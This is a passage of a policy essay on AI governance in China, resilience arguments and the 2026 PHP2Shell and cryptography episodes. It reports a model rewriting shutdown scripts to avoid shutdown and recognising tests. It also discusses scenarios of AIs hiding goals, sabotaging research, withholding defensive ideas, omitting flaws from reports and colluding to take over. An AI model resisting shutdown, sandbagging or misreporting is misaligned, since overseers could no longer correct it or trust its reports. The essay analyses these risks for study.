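But the document does not give that official any test results. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous version, which covered chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, was not binding. A standards committee can't make the new version law by itself. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article, in a chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, commits the state to improving how it monitors and evaluates risks. In an interview summarized in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan says that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules rely mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

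The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tests models. In July 2025 it released safety ratings for 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable", a category below low risk. CAICT has published most such results without naming the models. Companies choose whether to register for its annual evaluations, so a company with a worrying model could simply not register.

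CAICT's summer 2026 programme included a measure of how independently AI can write code. This is closer to what an observer would need to detect automated research, though coding is only part of research. A separate state-led benchmark announced in July covers more familiar risks, such as data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

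The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a strategy for managing frontier risks in July 2025, along with the results of its own tests, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* China therefore has people who can do this work, but *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, reports that it lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the Western institutes, is a network of existing organizations. Some of its members test models, but it does no testing of its own.

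A newer group, chaired by Shanghai AI Lab director Zhou Bowen, might connect the testers to people with power. Zhou's deputies come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team, a police research institute and a state security-evaluation centre. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for anticipating frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China.

Some of the best public evidence comes from the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) by Concordia AI, an AI safety organization. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but had no veto over the findings. Concordia examined hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It found that the model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without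 added safeguards and in 12% with them.

Concordia AI warns that the model often identified the shutdown tests as tests, so either percentage might differ in real use. The evaluators also sent their requests through an online interface and did not report on DeepSeek's internal models. As in METR's reviews of Anthropic, the outside evaluators needed the company's cooperation.

On 3 December DeepSeek published its own rules for releasing models. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three tiers for each kind of risk:

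1. L1 is for models less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish their weights after the usual safety tests.
2. L2 is for models that match or beat the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones. These need further analysis and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
3. L3 is for models that match or beat the best closed ones. DeepSeek may publish them only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

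Concordia found that V4 Pro 0813 was below the strongest open-weight model in all five areas, which would put it in L1. The tiers are relative, so a model could drop from L2 to L1 when a competitor released something more dangerous. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's own departments and can invite outside experts, but the policy as Liu describes it gives the government no vote.

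MiniMax reported more alarming results for M4. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, the company found that M4 could break published cryptographic schemes that nobody was known to have broken, and could attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax withheld some abilities from the public version and planned to offer them to a few Chinese research institutions. The article quotes Liu Wei, an academic in Beijing, who called such restrictions self-initiated. It mentions no government test, though a state newspaper would have had good reason to praise one.

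Most Chinese releases come with far less information. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases that nine companies have made since 2021. The companies published safety results for the specific model in only 31 cases, and by launch in nine. Many of the other releases may have been minor models, and companies may have tested them privately.

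Chinese security agencies could also be testing models in secret. They can download an open model as easily as CAISI can, and they could probably persuade a company to hand over a closed one. Since 2018, the armed forces have had teams that look for commercial breakthroughs and report their assessments to superiors. The lack of published results is therefore weak evidence that the government doesn't know what these models can do, but better evidence that China has no routine testing that would catch a dangerous model before someone thought to ask about it. The most detailed public government tests of Chinese models' hacking skills currently come from the US and UK.

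### How unified Chinese control is

Specialists who emphasize central power can point to Ant, Manus and the travel limits. CNAS (2026) lists "state instrumentalization, in which the CCP directly wields AI systems" among the risks of Chinese AI. On this view, private ownership matters little because no founder could refuse an order from the party leadership. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that Chinese regulators look independent only until the political mood changes.

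Other specialists see much bargaining below the top leadership. Asia Society's Center for China Analysis calls the system "fragmented by design", with agencies that overlap and check one another. The CAC handles content and data, the industry ministry handles standards, and the NDRC handles planning and increasingly intervenes in deals. The commerce ministry handles export controls, but the NDRC can overrule it in sensitive cases. Xi has also divided responsibility for AI among several senior officials.

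Companies sometimes get their way. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, which no developer of a large model could do. The final rules, issued three months later, required only that developers take effective steps to improve the data's truth and accuracy. The National Data Administration, created that year to break up the large stores of data held by big technology companies, reportedly met resistance when it tried to list what data they had.

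Local governments also have their own interests. ChinAI summarizes a study of real estate and electric vehicles by the political scientist Ling Chen, which describes local actors buying export data to appear to meet central targets. A city that had invested in an AI lab might be similarly reluctant to report the lab's problems.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Central leaders can stop a share sale, a takeover or a foreign trip, often within days and with little explanation, but they have more trouble making companies do something complicated for years. *Local detours on a narrow path* cites a finding that AI regulators enforce their rules in campaigns that are "selective and uneven". Such campaigns can frighten a whole industry for a few months, but they are a poor way to check thousands of training runs.

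Open-weight releases do not show how much control Beijing has over developers, because both the companies and the state benefit from them. The releases bring companies attention, staff and investment, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that a chip shortage makes it hard for companies to serve many users while training the next model. Beijing gains goodwill abroad and a way to undercut American companies, so a state with complete control might have chosen the same policy. An attempt by Beijing to stop a release that a company badly wants would be better evidence. Legal experts at a roundtable in May 2026 proposed barring the most sensitive models from public release or keeping them in the country, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may adopt some kind of tiered system.

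### What this means for *AI 2027* and Plan A

If Xi can redirect the labs at will, the absence of a DeepCent-led collective in December 2026 reflects his preferences, which could change. The Straits Times reports that Chinese officials are deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against them. A serious cyberattack that they blamed on an American model could quickly lead to a merger, perhaps before Washington had agreed on one of its own. *AI 2027* would then be right about the order of events, even if its dates were too early.

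If companies and ministries can bargain, the scenario's concentration of chips and researchers is more plausible than its pooling of algorithms. Officials already influence which chips companies buy, and they could send most new ones to a single site. The travel limits suggest that they could keep researchers there too. Getting rivals to reveal their best algorithms would be harder, because a company that resists listing its data has even more reason to hide its research. A team can also appear to comply by handing over last year's methods. DeepCent might then have most of the country's chips but a smaller share of its best algorithms. In that case, the American committee that voted in fear of a two-month gap would have had more time than it thought.

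China and the United States also differ less in their control over AI developers than they do in the story. American officials forced a leading model offline within a day, and Chinese officials unwound a foreign takeover. Both governments have used export rules on AI companies, and both countries still had several competing labs at the end of 2026. But China can hold on to its researchers in a way that Washington can't, which would matter a great deal in a forced merger.

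Complete party control over Chinese labs would both help and hurt Plan A. Beijing could order every lab to stop at the agreed ceiling on capability and expect prompt obedience. But it could also order one lab to continue in secret, and the staff would find it hard to go abroad and tell anyone. American negotiators who believe Xi has complete control over his labs should therefore worry more about a secret state project than about companies disobeying him.

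If its control is weaker, Beijing might sign an agreement in good faith and still fail to carry it out. Chips smuggled past American export controls would be especially hard to count, since their owners have good reason to keep them out of official records. Local officials would probably have to help with the count, including those whose cities had invested in the labs. Plan A leaves little room for errors in that count. If foreign inspectors found an undeclared data centre, they would have to work out whether Beijing had known about it.

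Plan A also needs Chinese regulators who can judge whether a new way of training models is safe. Golden shares and travel bans don't give them that ability. Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT could supply some of the testers and the CAC the authority, but nobody has yet combined them. Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), though Chinese standards let developers hire outside assessors. Beijing could start by requiring the kind of test that DeepSeek chose to buy, and by extending that requirement to models that a company doesn't plan to release.

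## How well institutions outside the labs can adapt and defend

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has a dependable way to examine the models that labs keep for their own use. Narayanan and Kapoor, and separately Buterin, would rely less on such examinations for safety and more on making hospitals, power grids and websites able to survive an attack. This would require a different kind of state capacity, because governments would have to fund and coordinate work by thousands of organizations, most of which have never dealt with an AI lab.

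### Resilience and nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience suits AI better than lawsuits over harms, because it is often hard to prove what caused a harm. They sort resilience policies into four groups.

| Policy group | Examples | Would it help in any future? |
|---|---|---|
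| General strength of society | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Yes |
| Groundwork for defence and policy | Research on risks, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, technical staff in government, AI literacy | Yes |
| Direct protections | Early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, incident reporting, whistleblower protection | Yes |
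| Spreading out AI and its oversight | Competition, open model releases, AI widely available for defence, several regulators in place of one | Only if AI is normal; it could make a superintelligence harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor describe all but one of their proposals as "no regret" policies, which would be worth having even if they are wrong about AI. Kokotajlo's group endorsed some of these in the two camps' joint essay. The exception is spreading out AI and its oversight, which Narayanan and Kapoor would do cautiously, with governments ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult with open models, because even if a government stops encouraging new releases, it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

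"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation partly because, it argues, governments could not enforce it. Many organizations publish their code, data and training methods, and even a frontier training run costs little by the standards of a large state. As training gets cheaper, regulators would need increasingly harsh measures to stop the same actors from building an equally capable model.

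They also call nonproliferation brittle, because it makes safety depend on a single barrier. If someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the barrier fails for everyone at once, and a government that relied on it will have neglected its other defences. Restricting AI to a few companies also means that many products rely on the same model, so attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

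Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put defences where attacks arrive than in the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can block a fraudulent email whoever wrote it. They would also screen orders for materials that could be used to make bioweapons. They expect the same defences to help against a misaligned AI.

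### What a "hobbled" government can do

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their view that AI will affect the economy slowly but thought its dangers justified "extraordinary" regulation. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking through an emergency declaration or executive order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they think it needs.

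The directive against Fable 5 had all three. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip export controls modest by comparison. They also accept that voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare.

Kapoor and Narayanan also caution that slow adoption is only limited reassurance, because attackers don't need the years that a hospital, for example, needs to reorganize around a new technology. Safety from misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and they think defenders usually can. Their example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that people can't match, and anyone can download one, but defenders have benefited most because they have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet had a painful period when 15-year-olds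 could take down leading websites, and they don't expect the AI transition to be smooth either.

By their account, resilience requires a government to pass laws, allocate money, coordinate agencies, build early warning systems and quickly tell schools, hospitals and small businesses what to fix. They concede that American state capacity has been "hobbled by decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism". A president can restrict an AI company with an order, but protecting the country's hospitals takes Congress, several agencies and the hospitals themselves. They think this is why governments are tempted to take extraordinary measures.

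The concession seriously weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's argument as a forecast. A government this weak will probably neglect resilience and then resort to emergency powers after a shock. They themselves warn that policymakers who don't invest now may end up taking harsher and less effective action later. Their optimism therefore depends on a reform of American government that they recommend but give little reason to expect.

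The argument holds up better as advice, because incompetence hurts nonproliferation too. Suppose ten companies hold a dangerous model and each has a 5% chance a year of having it stolen. The chance of at least one theft within a year is about 40%, and after a theft the restriction protects nobody. A slow programme that secures only 60% of hospitals against hackers still protects those hospitals. The two policies can also work together, because even if nonproliferation gains only a few months, the most Kapoor and Narayanan think it can, hospitals can use those months to repair their software.

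### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that the scenario is inconsistent because it expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029 but leaves most people's defences roughly where they are. Buterin starts with the bioweapon that kills nearly everyone in the scenario's race ending. He suggests that air filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant tests by a factor of 3, and a simple immune boost by a factor of 1.5. Together these give an 18-fold reduction, within his overall range of 10 to 20. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that number down to one or fewer and the outbreak would die out, but a 10-fold reduction would not be enough to stop it.

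The result also depends on how many buildings have the equipment. If half of transmission happens in rooms without filters or lamps, better air cuts total transmission by a factor of only 1.6, and the combined reduction falls to about sevenfold. A typical measles case would then still infect two other people. Leaving a programme half-finished therefore weakens protection against a contagious disease much more than protection against hackers.

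Buterin agrees that many of these measures would be unrealistic to install quickly today. He replies that *AI 2027* does not describe today's world, and that a defence good enough to make an attack partly fail might deter an AI from trying. Collective defences on this scale would need three conditions:

- Local authorities run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all. Governments could lose this by all relying on one supplier, such as the data company Palantir, or keep it by choosing locally developed, open-source technology.
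- The leading AI cannot hack every country's or city's defences at once. Buterin thinks cybersecurity will eventually favour defenders, because developers with good AI tools can find their own bugs before they release any code.
- People still want to defend themselves. He would protect them from a very persuasive AI with a more varied media and with personal AI systems that check claims on their behalf. He thinks it may be enough at first to equip politicians, civil servants and programmers.

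His evidence on cybersecurity is thin. It includes a chart of falling bug rates that he got from an AI research tool, and he acknowledges that he is more optimistic than many experts. His reasoning is stronger than the chart, at least for new software, but it is less reassuring about the enormous amount of old code, which attackers may target first.

### Defensive tools from a misaligned AI

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's reply, the AI researcher Abram Demski objected that in *AI 2027* AI would produce all the filters, tests and security software, and the best AIs would be working together against humanity. If an invention threatened their takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

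Tom Davidson, another researcher, proposed a way to check whether OpenBrain's AI was holding back good ideas for defense. Staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up a separate list. A good idea that appeared only on the human list would be some evidence that it was. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would act on it. He pointed out that OpenAI does not pursue every reform that outsiders think would prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and most people do not treat this as proof of bad intent. A deceptive AI's omissions could escape suspicion in the same way. Lukas Finnveden thought the check could work if all of OpenBrain took it seriously. Kokotajlo accepted that this would be a different situation from the one in his story, where the company's leaders trust the AI.

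Buterin did not join that discussion, but his essay, published a day earlier, offers an answer. He argues that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so power has to stay spread among many. He favours publicly supported AI and a more welcoming attitude to open models, but does not think openness alone justifies speeding up the frontier. Kokotajlo agreed that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier on this view.

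Spreading out power helps only if at least one strong AI is trustworthy. If each of five AIs had an independent 30% chance of being trustworthy, the chance that at least one was would be 83%. But Demski noted that even hundreds of companies would train their models with similar methods and data. If the five were either all trustworthy or all untrustworthy, the chance would still be 30%. Finnveden added that several misaligned AIs might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

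The disagreement therefore matters for governments well before any attack. Davidson took Buterin's argument as a reason to oppose merging the labs into a single project, a merger the president largely carries out in the slowdown ending. A government that wants Buterin's defences has to keep several independent developers in business and buy from more than one of them.

### What Britain's scenarios leave blank

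The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) describes five futures and scores each from 1 to 5 on several scales. A high access score means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and anyone can use their AI. A high security score means that people stay in control and misuse does less harm.

| Scenario | AI capability | Access | Security | Attack and defence in 2030 |
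|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | Defence generally keeps pace |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | Attack generally outpaces defence |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | Defensive AI blunts most large-scale threats |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | AI mostly obeys, but serious misuse persists |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | The leading AI hides its goals and controls critical systems |

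AI is equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but defenders keep up only in Slow Burn. The main difference is that open models nearly match closed ones in Open Frontier, which gives criminals and hostile states better tools. If that is plausible, open releases could be harmful even without superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to recommend them only cautiously.

Take-Off closely resembles *AI 2027*, down to a leaked memo about an AI that tried to evade its overseers. In Take-Off, the US government gives Britain and other close allies limited access to the best systems several months after getting them itself, and Britain has lost much of its influence.

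The scenarios leave out any policy intervention by the UK government so that departments can test their own plans against each future. They therefore assume nothing about how competent the British state is. The office warns that AI could cause serious and even existential harm "without government intervention", but it doesn't estimate how well Britain could intervene. A department could find that a plan helps in all five futures and still lack the staff to carry it out.

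### The PHP flaws

An emergency in October 2026 tested some of these defences. PHP is a free programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on someone else's server. In one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-built data, which PHP later treated as valid. On one common type of server, an attacker could trigger this before any of the website's own code ran, so site owners could not prevent it by programming carefully.

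A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the memory flaw two years earlier, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The developer was fixing a problem found by an outside audit that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funded in 2024, the kind of ordinary public spending that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. But nobody could demonstrate an attack, and every possible repair risked breaking something else. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a repair, so the work stalled repeatedly, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

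On 11 August 2026 Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Fixing it became the PHP Foundation's top security priority. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), the plan was to get fixes quietly to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone.

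The public fix arrived 71 days after the August reports. Testers estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, so the defenders finished before an attacker using one was likely to catch up. Their response to the first signs in 2024 took several times longer than that gap, and a similar delay after August would have given attackers time to catch up.

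The flaws' official identification numbers began to circulate online on the afternoon of 20 October, two days before the planned release, so the developers brought the release forward by a day. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) recounts that one of them, Daniel Scherzer, submitted the changes at 6:30 a.m. on four hours' sleep. At least one attacker may already have known about the flaws, because Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October.

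Governments mostly protected themselves from the PHP flaws by taking websites and services offline. *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Finland suspended its online public services and the Dutch cybersecurity agency took down its own website. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to install the updates immediately. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation also temporarily limited access to their sites. Many feared that AI would let attackers exploit the flaws faster than organizations could fix them, and *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes one researcher's warning that exploitation might happen "instantly, on a large scale".

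Many operators were poorly prepared. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to check that it had worked. A government could cheaply fix part of this problem by requiring public bodies to keep a list of the software they use.

SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks on real ones. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) had described "mass activity" soon after the release. The two accounts are consistent if most of that activity was scanning or failed attempts.

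Whittaker credits partly the early, secret distribution of fixes and partly luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria judged in a second-week note that none of the public attack programs worked. Calif and another security firm, Trail of Bits, apparently had working ones and kept them private. The lack of reported break-ins also doesn't prove there were none, because a skilled intruder would try to stay hidden.

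Six weeks later, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. The shutdowns were probably sensible given what operators knew that day, because a few hours offline did most of them far less harm than losing control of a server would have. The emergency was not quite over. On 19 November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

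The episode gives Buterin's argument mixed support. AI helped the defenders find the flaws in time, and Finland could disconnect its services without anyone else's permission, which is an advantage of local control. But one language ran most of the web, so a single flaw threatened a large part of it at once. The quickest repairs also relied on a few very large hosts, while scattered servers stayed vulnerable for longer, so the local control that makes it harder for an attacker to seize every system also makes it harder to repair them all.

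Money was a problem throughout. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), published a week before the emergency, described a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. AI had added to their work by producing many reports, including more than 100 since July that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Most of the businesses and governments that use PHP pay nothing towards its upkeep, and a few million dollars of public money a year would make a noticeable difference.

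### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the announcement, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics to resist attack by quantum computers.

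The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The agency also saw no immediate threat. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on, but Bitcoin's price still fell sharply.

The move to the newer standards had already sped up. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their switches forward to the first half of 2027. Most organizations will find switching harder than updating PHP, because cryptography is built into browsers, bank systems and devices, and both ends of a connection have to support the new method. Switching also won't protect messages that someone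 recorded beforehand and may one day be able to read.

Governments did have a replacement ready. The National Institute of Standards and Technology began its search for post-quantum algorithms in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. It was preparing for quantum computers, but the standards now help against a danger that came from AI. This is about the best example of a "no regret" policy, and it shows that a supposedly hobbled American government can do patient technical work, although this work took eight years.

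Withholding the methods does a little to limit their spread, which is useful while networks change over, but it won't work indefinitely. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third may well do the same, and it might not tell a government first. Britain is also in an uncomfortable position, because its experts could assess the discovery but heard about it from the US government, which had heard about it from the companies.

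### Outside attackers and a model inside a lab

The people who defended PHP had advantages that nobody would have against a misaligned model inside a lab. PHP's source code is public, so Calif, OpenAI and the security company Wiz could all study it. They could also prove what they found, because an attack on a test server either works or fails. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model or prove what is wrong with it in this way. Decoy servers and email filters also detect only the attacks that reach them, so they would not reveal Agent-4's sabotage of research inside OpenBrain.

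Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a system has to work well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so bad behaviour should show up early. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero, and they regard deception as an engineering problem that AI will help to solve. Their reply is less reassuring about a model that behaves well on minor tasks in order to be trusted to design its successor.

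AI scans alone can't show that software is free of serious flaws. Earlier in 2026 the PHP Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos, but it credits later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing the full danger of the memory flaw. There is no reason to suspect that Mythos hid anything, and a scan can miss a flaw for many ordinary reasons. But if a model did find a flaw and left it out of its report, readers couldn't tell this from an ordinary miss.
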